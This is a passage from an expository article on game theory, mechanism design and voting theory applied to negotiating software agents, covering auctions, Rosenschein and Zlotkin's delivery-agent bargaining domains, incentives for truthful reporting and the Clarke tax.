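# Game theory and voting theory in the design of rules for cooperation and conflict among software agents

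## Agents with different owners and the theory of the rules between them

A software agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals set by a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals often have to share work, storage or a decision, and nobody can order all of them to be helpful. Designers therefore write rules for how the agents interact, and take most of their theory from economics and political science. Game theory analyses choices whose results depend on the choices of others. Mechanism design, a branch of game theory, starts from the result the designer wants and looks for rules under which self-interested participants will bring it about. Voting theory studies how a group can turn many rankings into a single decision.

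In *Consenting Agents*, a September 1993 lecture, the computer scientists Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagined pocket computers, one built by IBM and another by Apple, that arrange meetings for their owners. Each device pursues what its own owner considers a good outcome. The devices share no common goal, and new models can join at any time. A device passes on information or does another a favour only if its owner gains by it. Software agents can still find themselves in this setting. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a 2026 paper, notes that A2A, a current standard for messages between agents, supports negotiation and the delegation of tasks between agents whose principals may be competitors.

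### One designer or many

The first research on groups of cooperating programs assumed a single designer. Its best-known product is the Contract Net, which Smith introduced in *The Contract Net* (1977) and specified in full in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980). The protocol distributes tasks over a network of processors. A processor with a task to hand out broadcasts an announcement with a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. Idle processors rank the announcements they have received and bid on the one that suits them best. The first processor, now the task's manager, compares the bids and awards the task to the best bidder, which may split it and announce the parts in turn. In the 1980 paper, Smith also simulated a network that maps vehicle traffic. Its managers had computing power but no sensors. Each sensor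 node replied to the nearest manager with its position and a list of its sensors, and the manager picked a set of nodes that covered its area.

The bids in that exchange contain no prices. Durfee and Rosenschein, in *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that the Contract Net relies on honest bids and involves no payment, and that the question of why one node should do another's work never comes up. The question doesn't need an answer there because one designer wrote all the nodes. Research of this type is called distributed problem solving. In multi-agent systems, in the term's original, narrower sense, separate designers determine the agents' preferences. A researcher in distributed problem solving who finds a behaviour that is good for the whole system can program it into every agent, but for a multi-agent system the researcher has to find rules that make the behaviour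 serve each agent's own interests.

The difference is easy to overstate. Durfee and Rosenschein point out that well-meaning nodes can still interfere with each other, for instance when the best-suited node is busy with a job that any other node could have done. They also doubt that an observer could tell the two kinds of system apart by watching them run. The systems differ in who controls the agents' preferences at design time.

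Researchers turned to game theory in the mid-1980s. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) named the older premise the "benevolent agent assumption", dropped it, and used the payoff matrix from game theory to describe agents whose goals partly conflict. In a chronology on a Hebrew University web page, Rosenschein dates the introduction of mechanism design to artificial intelligence to a 1989 paper on task sharing. A paper on the Clarke tax, a way of voting with payments, followed in 1991, and the book *Rules of Encounter* in 1994. Economists already had these tools. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), Leonid Hurwicz defined a mechanism in 1960 as a game in which participants send messages and a rule fixed beforehand assigns an outcome to each set of messages.

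### Protocol and strategy

A protocol is the public set of rules for an encounter, which specifies the moves agents may make and the outcomes that follow. A strategy is an agent's private plan for what to do under a given protocol. Rosenschein and Zlotkin compare this distinction to the difference between the rules of chess and how to play it well. Dash, Jennings and Parkes (2003) conclude in *Computational-Mechanism Design* that when agents represent distinct parties with conflicting goals, a designer can impose the protocol but cannot control the strategies.

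That is still a good deal of control, since the protocol determines which strategies succeed, and companies will program those. Rosenschein and Zlotkin imagine a standards meeting at which engineers from several manufacturers choose a protocol for scheduling. One engineer wants quick agreements, even if they are not the best possible. Another insists that no agent should be able to exploit the rest, and a third cares most about the average benefit. The theorist works out which properties each protocol has and leaves the choice to the engineers. Kraus (2001), in *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments*, explains why stability matters so much to such a committee. If a protocol has a stable set of strategies, the committee can recommend them to every manufacturer, and no manufacturer will do better by building something else.

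### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two companies each run a database agent, A and B. Each agent starts with a payoff of 1. Answering the other's queries lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. An agent cooperates if it answers the queries and defects if it ignores them. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
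| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are utilities, which measure how good an outcome is for the agent's principal. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy whatever the other agents do. The same holds for B, so both defect and each gets 1. This pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent gains by changing only its own strategy. An agent that switched to cooperation would get 0 instead of 1.

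An outcome is Pareto efficient if no change can make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, because both agents would get 2 instead of 1 if they both cooperated. The other three outcomes are Pareto efficient, including the two in which one agent gets everything and the other nothing, so a Pareto-efficient outcome need not be fair. A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by defecting, although all would be better off if all cooperated.

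A different protocol can remove the dilemma. Rosenschein and Genesereth let each agent submit, along with its move, a list of joint outcomes that it would accept. If the lists overlap, an arbiter picks an outcome from the overlap and both agents have to carry it out. Each agent can safely list its favourite outcome, in which it defects and the other cooperates. It also lists mutual cooperation, because the other agent will never accept that favourite. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome on both lists, so it becomes the deal. Rosenschein and Genesereth proved this for agents that know each other to be rational and treat the others' offers as fixed in advance. The model assumes that promises are binding, so when the programs have different owners, somebody has to enforce the deal.

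### Mechanisms and honest reports

A mechanism is a protocol that turns agents' reports or actions into an outcome and, in some cases, payments. In the notation of Dash and colleagues, agent *i* has private information θᵢ, its type, which fixes the utility uᵢ(θᵢ, o) that it gets from each outcome *o*. The mechanism consists of a set of permitted actions and a rule *g* that assigns an outcome to every combination of actions. In a direct mechanism the only permitted action is to report a type, truly or falsely. A direct mechanism is strategy-proof if the true report is a dominant strategy:

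uᵢ(θᵢ, g(θᵢ, r)) ≥ uᵢ(θᵢ, g(θ′, r)), for every false report θ′ and every set *r* of reports by the others.

The social welfare of a mechanism's outcome is the sum of all agents' utilities for that outcome. This sum is meaningful only if the utilities are measured on a common scale, such as money. An outcome is individually rational if no agent is worse off than it would have been if it had not taken part, which matters when participation is voluntary.

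Strategy-proofness is the strongest guarantee that Dash and colleagues discuss, because an agent needs no beliefs about the other agents. Bayesian-Nash equilibrium is a weaker standard, which requires only that an agent's strategy, honest or not, be best on average given what the agent believes. The agent must therefore know how its rivals' types are distributed and be able to rely on the rivals to play their equilibrium strategies.

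By the revelation principle, if a mechanism achieves an outcome in equilibrium, some direct mechanism can achieve the same outcome with honest reporting as an equilibrium. The direct mechanism collects the agents' reports, works out the moves they would have made in the original mechanism, and applies the original rules to those moves.

The revelation principle means that a theorist who wants to prove that no mechanism can do a certain job needs to check only direct mechanisms in which agents report their preferences truthfully. The principle is less helpful for designing software. Dash and colleagues note that it moves all the computation to the centre and assumes that agents can state their complete preferences, which may cover an enormous number of outcomes.

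### The telephone that takes bids

Rosenschein and Zlotkin use an imaginary telephone to show the effect of a protocol. When a customer dials a long-distance number, a chip in the handset collects bids from the carriers' computers in a split second. MCI would accept as little as 18 cents per minute, AT&T 20 and Sprint 23.

Under the obvious protocol, the lowest bid wins and the winner receives what it bid. MCI then has no reason to bid 18 cents. If its programmers expect the next-lowest bid to be 22 cents, they will bid 21 and keep 3 cents of extra profit. But if they guess wrong and AT&T bids 20, AT&T gets the call even though MCI could have carried it for less. Every carrier also has a reason to spend money on modeling its rivals' costs and finding out about their broken switching stations, although this spending doesn't help carry calls.

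In a second-price auction, or Vickrey auction, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. MCI's bid determines whether it wins but not the price it receives. The table shows MCI's gain for three possible bids, in cents per minute relative to its minimum of 18.

| MCI's bid | Lowest rival bid is 10 | Lowest rival bid is 20 | Lowest rival bid is 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 2 | 5 |
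| 18 (honest) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 21 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

In the table, bidding honestly never earns MCI less than another bid would, and this holds in general. If the lowest rival bid is *p*, winning is worth *p* − 18 to MCI. Bidding above 18 instead of 18 changes the result only when *p* lies between 18 and the higher bid, and then MCI loses a call it would have profited from. Bidding below 18 changes the result only when *p* lies between the lower bid and 18, and then MCI wins a call at a loss. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, and MCI doesn't need to study its rivals to choose its bid.

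The caller pays 20 cents for a call that MCI would have carried for 18. Rosenschein and Zlotkin treat the 2 cents as the price of these good properties and expect it to shrink as carriers multiply. This figure overstates the price a little, because MCI would not have bid 18 under the first rule. Dash and colleagues give the equilibrium for the reverse case, in which buyers compete for an item. If the values of *n* bidders come independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, each bidder in a first-price auction offers (*n* − 1)/*n* of its value. The seller's expected revenue is the same as in a second-price auction, so the second-price rule costs nothing on average under these conditions. It also spares bidders from needing to know *n* or the distribution.

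*Issues in Computational Vickrey Auctions* (Sandholm, 2000) reviews the rule's weaknesses for designers of agent systems. The auctioneer can lie. For example, a handset that works for the caller could invent a bid just above 18 cents and save almost the whole premium. Bidders can collude, for example if AT&T and Sprint agree to bid high and MCI shares the proceeds. Honest bids also reveal a company's costs to whoever runs the auction. The argument for honest bidding is weaker when a bidder's value depends on information that other bidders hold.

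An agent may not be honest even when honesty is provably its best strategy. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, report that people's bids in laboratory auctions deviate from theory by an average of 24.8 per cent of the expected theoretical bid under first-price rules, but only 5.6 per cent under second-price rules. Three large language models from 2024 also deviated more under first-price rules. GPT-5-mini, a later model that reasons at length before it answers, bid almost exactly as theory prescribes.

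Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, chose four models that still make mistakes and gave them values between 0 and 49 dollars in a second-price auction. All four bid too little, by 50 cents on average for Claude 3.5 Haiku and by $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. They then kept the allocation and payment rule but raised the price step by step, so that each agent decided only whether to stay or leave. Gemma's average shortfall fell to 30 cents. In the rising auction, an agent can see at each step that staying is safe as long as the price is below its value, without comparing hypothetical bids by its rivals. More capable models already bid close to their true values and had little to gain from the change.

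### Five attributes of a good standard

Rosenschein and Zlotkin judge protocols by five attributes:

- **Efficiency:** the agents do not pass up an agreement that would be better for one of them and worse for none.
- **Stability:** no agent has an incentive to depart from its strategy.
- **Simplicity:** the protocol needs little computation and communication.
- **Distribution:** no central decision-maker is necessary.
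- **Symmetry:** no agent plays a special role.

They credit the first telephone protocol with only distribution and symmetry, and the second with all five. Crediting them with distribution is generous, since the handset alone picks the winner. Kraus uses a similar list and adds a preference for protocols without money, because a payment system is expensive to run.

Few problems allow a protocol that meets every criterion. A simple protocol may need a central coordinator, and a stable one may waste some of the possible gains. Sometimes a theorem shows that the criteria conflict. The Nobel Prize account explains this with a seller who values a piano at *x* and a buyer who values it at *y*, neither of whom knows the other's value. Both name a price simultaneously, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade halfway between the two. The seller gains by naming a little more than *x*, because she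 loses only sales that would have earned her almost nothing and gets a better price in all the others. The buyer names a little less than *y* for the same reason. If both values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, then in the best equilibrium with linear bids they trade only when *y* exceeds *x* by more than 1/4. They therefore complete about 56 per cent of the sales that would benefit both, and achieve about 84 per cent of the total possible gain.

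Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no other mechanism does better in this case, as long as both parties are free to walk away and no outsider adds money. The theorem does not apply to the telephone example because the caller is known to want to make the call. Only the carriers have private information, and the caller covers the payment that gives them a reason to report it truthfully.

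## Two delivery agents dividing their work

In the telephone auction, the caller's money gives the carriers a reason to bid honestly, but two agents that trade favours have no outsider to pay them. Rosenschein and Zlotkin study this situation with two delivery agents, the "postmen", which must each deliver a sack of letters and return to the post office. Each agent tries only to minimise the distance it travels, and an extra letter for a street already on its route adds no distance. The agents can exchange letters before they set out, so if both have mail for the same street, one can take all of it and spare the other the trip.

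The two researchers distinguish three classes of encounter, and the postmen belong to the simplest. Much of this work is in their book *Rules of Encounter*, according to the Hebrew University page.

### Tasks, deals and gains

*Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives the general definition of a task-oriented domain. It consists of a set of possible tasks, a list of agents and a cost function *c*, which gives the cost for one agent to carry out any finite set of tasks. Doing no tasks has zero cost. The function is the same for every agent and is monotonic, which means that adding tasks never lowers the cost. Each agent can always finish its own tasks alone, and the other agent cannot interfere.

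The definition also covers tasks other than delivering mail. Two agents may need to query the same database, and their queries may share a subquery, such as a list of all female employees. Two others may each have faxes to send to London and Rome and pay only for each connection, so one can send all the London faxes and the other all the Rome faxes.

Let T₁ and T₂ be the agents' original sets of tasks. A deal is a new division (D₁, D₂) that covers all the same tasks. If the agents fail to agree, the conflict deal (T₁, T₂) applies and each does its own work. An agent's utility from a deal is the cost it saves:

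uᵢ = c(Tᵢ) − c(Dᵢ)

An agent that would have walked five miles alone and walks three under the deal gains two miles. The conflict deal gives both agents a gain of zero, so neither accepts a deal that makes it walk further than it would have alone. The negotiation set consists of the deals worth discussing, which are those that are both individually rational and Pareto efficient. It always contains at least one deal and often several, and the agents rank them in opposite orders.

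### Nash's answer to the bargaining problem

John Nash approached this problem in 1950 by listing conditions that a fair bargain should meet:

- Neither side gets less than it would without an agreement.
- The bargain is Pareto efficient.
- If the two sides are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- The units don't matter. The bargain stays the same if one side counts its gains in cents instead of dollars, or includes the money it already has in the bank.
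- Irrelevant alternatives don't matter. If some deals become unavailable but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.

Nash proved that the only rule meeting all five conditions is to choose the deal with the largest product of the two gains. His proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that each side gains exactly 1 from that deal. No other deal can then offer gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery that mostly gave the first deal and occasionally the other would have a product above 1. In a larger problem where every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less is available, efficiency and symmetry select (1, 1). By the last condition, (1, 1) is also the answer to the original problem.

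The argument relies on lotteries between deals, and a sack of letters can be divided in only finitely many ways. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore adopt the largest product as a reasonable target, without claiming that Nash's theorem applies directly to their agents. They also don't require the condition about irrelevant alternatives. If several deals tie, the agents take the one with the largest total gain, and they choose at random if a tie remains.

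### Who gives way

Two agents reach this deal in rounds by following the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, both propose a deal simultaneously. After the first round, an agent may only repeat its last proposal or concede something. The negotiation succeeds when one agent offers the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both do so at once, they toss a coin to choose between the two proposals. If neither concedes in a round, the negotiation fails and the conflict deal applies. Delay does not make a deal worth less, whereas it can in alternating-offers bargaining.

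The protocol leaves open which agent should concede. The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule in 1930 that compares how much risk of failure each side can bear. Suppose an agent's own proposal would give it 10 and the other's proposal would give it 2. If it holds out, it gets 10 or, if the talks fail, nothing. Holding out is worthwhile as long as the probability of failure is below 80 per cent. In general, an agent's risk limit is

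rᵢ = (uᵢ from its own proposal − uᵢ from the other's proposal) / uᵢ from its own proposal

The agent with the lower limit has more to lose from failure, so it concedes just enough to make the other agent concede next or to close the deal.

Suppose, for example, that two agents can choose among four deals.

| Deal | Agent 1 gains | Agent 2 gains | Product | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
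| B | 9 | 3 | 27 | 12 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| D | 2 | 8 | 16 | 10 |

Each opens with its favourite, and the negotiation runs as follows.

| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Limit of agent 1 | Limit of agent 2 | Next to concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | D | 0.80 | 0.88 | agent 1 |
| 2 | B | D | 0.78 | 0.63 | agent 2 |
| 3 | B | C | 0.44 | 0.50 | agent 1 |
| 4 | C | C | | | agreement |

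The agents settle on C, which has the largest product of gains. A little algebra shows that agent 1 has the lower limit exactly when its proposal has the smaller product. The agent whose proposal has the smaller product therefore concedes each time, until they reach the proposal with the largest product. John Harsanyi showed in 1956 that Zeuthen's rule and Nash's conditions lead to the same bargain.

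Zlotkin and Rosenschein report that strategies based on Zeuthen's rule form a Nash equilibrium under the protocol. Agents that know each other's tasks can skip the negotiation rounds and calculate the deal directly.

The result does not maximise social welfare, because deal B would save the agents 12 units in total instead of 11. If agent 1 could pay agent 2 an amount worth 3.5 units to accept B, both would be better off than under C, but the model contains no money.

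### A hidden letter

So far, each agent knows what is in the other's sack. If the sacks are opaque, both agents must announce their letters before they bargain, which gives them a chance to lie.

In Rosenschein and Zlotkin's example, the streets form a loop 8 units long. Agent 1 has one letter for box *b*, 1 unit from the post office in one direction, and one for box *f*, 3 units away in the other. Agent 2 has one letter for box *e*, halfway round the loop. Working alone, each agent would walk 8 units, but one agent can deliver all three letters by walking the loop once. If both are honest, they toss a coin and the loser makes all the deliveries while the winner stays at the post office, so each expects to walk 4 units.

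Now suppose that agent 1 announces only the letter for *f* and hides the one for *b*. It appears to need to walk only 6 units alone, so it can't be expected to accept the 8-unit loop. Agent 2 would walk 8 units anyway and can deliver the letter for *f* without walking farther. The only efficient deal that both can accept sends agent 2 round the loop with both announced letters. Agent 1 then walks only 2 units, to *b* and back, to deliver the hidden letter.

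### A letter that doesn't exist

An agent can also claim work it doesn't have. In the 1996 paper's example, both agents have letters for two boxes on separate roads, one 2 units from the post office and the other 1 unit away. Alone, each agent would walk 6 units in round trips. Honest agents take one box each and toss a coin for the nearer one. One walks 4 units and the other walks 2, so each saves 3 units on average.

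Agent 1 now invents a third letter, a phantom, addressed to a house 3 units beyond the nearer box. Agent 2 would never agree to go that far, so the agents assign that road to agent 1, which visits the nearer box, turns round and saves 4 units. Agent 2 gets the longer road and cannot check whether the third letter existed.

Both lies work because the agents have only a few ways to divide the letters, so a small change in what an agent announces can change which division they agree on. Rosenschein and Zlotkin's remedy is to let the agents bargain over probabilities. In a mixed deal, the agents agree on two bundles of tasks and hold a lottery over who gets which. An all-or-nothing deal is the special case in which one bundle contains all the tasks and the other is empty.

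Let c₁ and c₂ be the agents' costs of working alone, and c₁₂ the cost for one agent of doing everything. The largest product of gains then comes from splitting the savings equally. In an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1 has to do all the work with probability

p = (c₁₂ + c₁ − c₂) / 2c₁₂

and each agent saves (c₁ + c₂ − c₁₂)/2 on average.

If agent 1 hides a letter, the formula gives it a 3/8 chance of losing the lottery and walking the loop, a distance of 8 that takes it past *b*. If it wins, it still has to walk 2 to deliver the hidden letter. It walks 4.25 on average, more than the 4 it could expect if it were honest. If it invents a phantom letter, it has a 3/4 chance of delivering everything, and it walks 4.5 on average instead of 3. In the other 1/4 of cases, it has to hand over all its letters, including one that it doesn't have.

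An agent that can forge a letter on demand avoids this problem. Rosenschein and Zlotkin call such a task a decoy, and illustrate it with a postman who scribbles a sweepstakes notice to an unnamed resident. An agent can gain from a decoy even in an all-or-nothing lottery. In their example of this, agent 1's round costs 6 alone, agent 2's costs 4, and the combined round costs 7. If both agents are honest, each saves 1.5. Agent 1's shortcut home passes box *h*, for which neither agent has mail. Agent 1 claims to have a letter for *h*, which adds nothing to its own round but raises the cost of the combined round to 9. The apparent savings shrink from 3 to 1, and the lottery shifts in agent 1's favour.

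Agent 1 now saves 1.72 and agent 2 only 0.5. By lying, agent 1 gains about a fifth of a unit, while agent 2 loses a full unit and sometimes makes a real detour to deliver junk mail.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that under all-or-nothing deals, an agent whose round is longer than the other's can invent letters for addresses it already passes without risk of doing worse, and it may do better. The agent needs to know only that its round is the longer one.

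### Where lying pays

Whether a lie can pay depends on the cost function. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three properties, each stricter than the one before:

- **Subadditive:** doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. The postmen's domain is subadditive because they return to the post office. If they could stop at their last address, two deliveries that cost 1 each in opposite directions would cost 3 together.
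- **Concave:** an additional set of tasks never adds more cost to a large set than to a smaller set contained in it. The database domain is concave. The postmen's domain is concave if the streets form a tree, with no loops.
- **Modular:** the cost of two sets together is the sum of their costs minus the cost of the tasks they share. The fax domain is modular. So is the postmen's if every address has its own road from the post office.

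The table covers encounters between two agents. "Pays" means the lie is profitable in at least some encounters, and "never" means it is profitable in none.

| Domain | Type of deal | Hidden task | Phantom | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Plain division | pays | pays | pays |
| | All-or-nothing | never | never, given a penalty | pays |
| | Any lottery | pays | never, given a penalty | pays |
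| Concave | Plain division | pays | pays | pays |
| | All-or-nothing | never | never | never |
| | Any lottery | pays | never | never |
| Modular | Plain division | pays | never | never |
| | All-or-nothing | never | never | never |
| | Any lottery | pays | never | never |

The penalty applies when an agent has to hand over a phantom letter and cannot. It must be severe enough to outweigh the chance of getting away with the lie.

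In a concave domain, an agent cannot gain by adding decoys under all-or-nothing deals. Suppose agent 1 adds decoys to its list. By concavity, they raise the cost of the combined work, c₁₂, by no more than they raise the cost of agent 1's own work, c₁. Agent 2's saving is (c₁ + c₂ − c₁₂)/2, so it is at least as large as before. The two agents' true total saving is no larger than it was without the decoys, because the real work still has to be done and the original c₁₂ was the lowest cost of doing it. Agent 1 therefore cannot have gained. The argument does not apply to the postman's junk mail because the shortcut creates a loop. Box *h* added nothing to agent 1's round and 2 to the combined one, which cannot happen in a concave domain.

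Allowing a wider choice of lotteries means that an agent can again benefit from hiding a letter, even in modular domains. Suppose there are six boxes, each on its own road and a round trip of 2 from the post office. Each agent has letters for five boxes, four of which are common to both. If both agents are honest, each saves 4 by sharing the work. If agent 1 hides a letter for one of the common boxes, the agents may agree on a lottery that gives agent 1 a 3/4 chance of visiting only that box and one other. Agent 1 can then drop off the hidden letter while delivering agent 2's, and it saves 4.5 on average. An all-or-nothing lottery never gives agent 1 a short trip that includes that box, so the same lie would save it only about 3.8 on average.

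A standards committee that knows its domain is concave could therefore prescribe all-or-nothing deals and not have to guard against lies. In subadditive domains this restriction doesn't increase the total distance, since one agent can make all the deliveries without travelling farther than two would together. But the work is divided very unevenly on any given day, and the mail may arrive later because one agent delivers all of it while the other sits idle, although the model doesn't take time into account.

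### When goals clash

Postmen never obstruct each other, but agents in a state-oriented domain, the second class, can. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein define an agent's goal as a set of acceptable final states of the world. One agent's actions can have side effects that help or hinder the other's goal. In their example, a husband and wife share a car and both want to drive to work, but if one takes it, the other has no car. At the weekend, the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, and his wife clears it by driving to a baseball game.

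Agents may now have to do more work than they would alone. An agent that does so can never gain if its utility is the work it saves compared with working alone, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein measure utility differently. They give each goal a worth, the most work the agent would do to achieve it, and define utility as that worth minus the work the agent does.

In an example with stacks of blocks, each agent could reach its own goal alone in two moves, but achieving both goals takes a joint plan in which one agent makes six moves and the other makes two. If agent 1 values its goal at 3 moves and agent 2 values its goal at 6, the combined value exceeds the eight moves required by 1. The agents split this surplus equally by holding a lottery that gives agent 1 the two-move role with probability 7/8. Agent 1 then expects to make 2.5 moves and agent 2 expects to make 5.5, although they differ only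 in how much they value their goals. An agent can therefore reduce its expected work by understating how much it values its goal.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that two delivery agents can reach an acceptable deal that achieves both their goals if and only if a joint plan meets two conditions. The plan's total cost must not exceed the sum of the worths the agents assign to their goals, and the cheaper role in the plan must not cost more than the smaller worth.

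If no plan passes, the agents are in conflict. They could toss a coin to decide which goal to pursue, and a fair coin gives the largest product of gains whatever the goals are worth, as long as neither is already satisfied. But tossing the coin immediately can waste an opportunity to cooperate. Suppose both agents want to reverse the same stack of two blocks, but one wants another block moved left and the other wants it moved right. Reversing the stack costs 8 for one agent alone, but 2 each if they work together. Moving the other block costs 2, and each agent's goal is worth 12.

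If the agents toss the coin first, the winner does everything at a cost of 10, and each expects to gain ½ × (12 − 10) = 1. In a semi-cooperative deal, they first reverse the stack together and then toss the coin. The winner goes on alone and moves the last block. Each expects ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3. (The paper prints 4 for this example, which leaves out the work that the loser has already done. Its own formula gives 3.)

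Semi-cooperative deals can also be attractive when both goals are achievable together. In one example, a plan that satisfies both agents gives each a gain of 2. If they instead complete only the part their goals share and let chance decide whose goal to finish, one agent's goal goes unmet, but each has an expected gain of 4. This happens only when the goals are worth little more than the effort of achieving them.

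The agents can do better still if the loser of the toss is willing to keep working. Suppose that one agent wants to reverse one stack and leave a second as it is, while the other wants the opposite. Each goal is worth 10 to the agent that wants it, and achieving it costs 8 for one agent working alone or 2 per agent if they work together. The two goals have nothing in common, so semi-cooperation doesn't help, and each agent expects 1 from a toss whose winner then works alone. If they instead toss a coin and together carry out the winner's goal, each expects 3. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a multi-plan deal. It gives each agent more than the 2 it could gain if it were alone in the world.

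Honesty is harder to secure here, because an agent that hides part of its goal may see the other agent achieve it by accident, whereas a postman who hides a letter has to deliver it himself. In another of the block puzzles, honest agents gain 4 each. If one of them pretends to have a less demanding goal, the other does most of the work, and the only final state that satisfies both declared goals is the one the liar wanted, so the liar gains 6. Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not construct a mechanism that gives agents a reason to be honest when goals are private. They did find one for cases where the goals are known and only their worth is private, but it was less efficient than a more tolerant alternative under which agents could still gain by lying.

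In the third class, worth-oriented domains, an agent gives each state a value instead of dividing states into success and failure. Rosenschein and Zlotkin use the example of the Tileworld, a grid on which agents push tiles into holes of different values. Each agent would most like to fill all of its own holes, but it can settle for filling some. This makes compromise easier, because the agents can bargain over how much of each goal to achieve as well as who does the work.

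### How much depends on the assumptions

All these results are supported by proofs and small worked examples, so their practical value depends on how well the assumptions fit the application. Zlotkin and Rosenschein list six assumptions: agents maximise expected utility, each negotiation is independent of the others, utilities are comparable, all agents have equal abilities and costs, promises are binding, and no money changes hands.

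The formula above assumes that both agents have equal costs, because the lotteries can give either agent either role. If one postman has a van and the other a bicycle, the cost of a route depends on who wins the toss, and the formula no longer applies. This may be one of the easier assumptions to drop. Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that multi-plan deals may not need it, since the agents can balance their gains by weighting the coin that chooses between the two plans.

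This analysis assumes that the postmen meet only once. If they met every morning, they could take turns instead of tossing coins, and a regular liar would risk its reputation. They could also exchange favours today for promises of favours tomorrow. Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave such promises aside because it is hard to say when an agent should believe them, and because an agent could keep settling old promises by making new ones. In a single encounter, though, the loser of a coin toss has every reason to walk away unless promises are binding.

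An agent that maximises expected utility prefers a 51 per cent chance of 100 dollars to a certain 50 dollars. A company may accept such gambles across thousands of small deliveries, but it is less likely to accept one on a single large job. The all-or-nothing deals that best prevent lying also carry the most risk.

The designers must also know the domain, which is a harder requirement. They have to agree on a cost function and establish whether it is concave, which it may not be on an ordinary street map with loops. The agents also have to compute this function. For a postman, that means finding the shortest round trip through a set of addresses, which is the travelling salesman problem and is very difficult for large sets. Zlotkin and Rosenschein explicitly set aside the question of how to compute deals efficiently.

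Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee's Recursive Modeling Method needs no agreed protocol. As Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe it, each agent builds a model of the other, including the other's model of it, and uses this to estimate the value of possible actions and messages. The method suits agents that meet without a common standard. But without a protocol, designers have no rules they can adjust to make lying unprofitable, and each agent has to spend effort on second-guessing that the postmen's rules are meant to make unnecessary.

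Even where the table lists honesty as guaranteed, the guarantee is weaker than in the second-price auction, because honesty is a Nash equilibrium rather than a dominant strategy. Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider this sufficient because the standards committee recommends a strategy along with the protocol. They also accept protocols with several equilibria if the designers can agree on an efficient one. This is reasonable for manufacturers who attend the same meeting, but less reasonable for a newcomer who wasn't part of the agreement.

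The ban on money leads to inefficient outcomes in conflicts, because a fair coin often gives the prize to the agent that values it less. With side payments, the agent with more to gain could achieve its goal and give half of its gain to the other, which would be both fair and efficient. Zlotkin and Rosenschein acknowledge this but leave side payments out. Payments can also reward agents for telling the truth, which would be useful in the state-oriented domains where lotteries fail to do so.

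## Planning agents that vote with payments

Zlotkin and Rosenschein ruled out money and found no way to make agents honest about private goals. Ephrati and Rosenschein allowed payments in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* (1991). They considered a group of agents that share a world and must agree on which state to bring about next. In their view, negotiation mainly serves to reveal what each agent wants, and the best state can then be calculated. If a vote can reveal the same information, the agents don't need to negotiate.

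An ordinary ballot shows how an agent ranks the states but not how strongly it prefers one to another, and, by the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, agents can sometimes gain by voting dishonestly. Agents can show the strength of their preferences by bidding an amount of money, positive or negative, on every state. Suppose the state with the highest total wins, its supporters pay their bids, and some of the money compensates its opponents. An agent that expects its favourite to win anyway will then bid less than the state is worth to it, and if several agents do this, a worse state may win. Economists call this the free-rider problem.

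### The Clarke tax

Edward Clarke published a solution in 1971, which Tideman and Tullock, in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, developed further. Agents bid as before, but each pays only for the difference its bid makes to the others. Let Wⱼ(k) be the worth that agent *j* declares for state *k*, and let k* be the state with the highest total. Agent *i* pays

tᵢ = maxₖ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wⱼ(k) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ Wⱼ(k*)

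The first term is the best total the others could have had without agent *i*, and the second is their total under the chosen state. If agent *i* doesn't change the result, the terms are equal and the agent pays nothing.

In Ephrati and Rosenschein's first example, five agents vote on three states. The table combines agents 1 and 3, neither of which changes the result.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Winner if the agent abstains | Tax |
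|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents 1 and 3 combined | 18 | −9 | −9 | state 3, if either one abstains | 0 |
| Agent 2 | −36 | 12 | 24 | state 1, by 17 to 5 over state 3 | 12 |
| Agent 4 | −18 | −15 | 33 | state 2, by 5 to −4 over state 3 | 9 |
| Agent 5 | 17 | 2 | −19 | state 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | −19 | −10 | 29 | | 21 |

State 3 wins. Without agent 2, state 1 would have won, and the other four agents would have been better off by 12 in total, so agent 2 pays a tax of 12. It could avoid the tax by bidding less and letting state 1 win, but state 3 is worth 60 more to it than state 1.

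The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy takes only a few lines. Let wᵢ(k) be the true worth of state *k* to agent *i*. After tax, the agent's utility is

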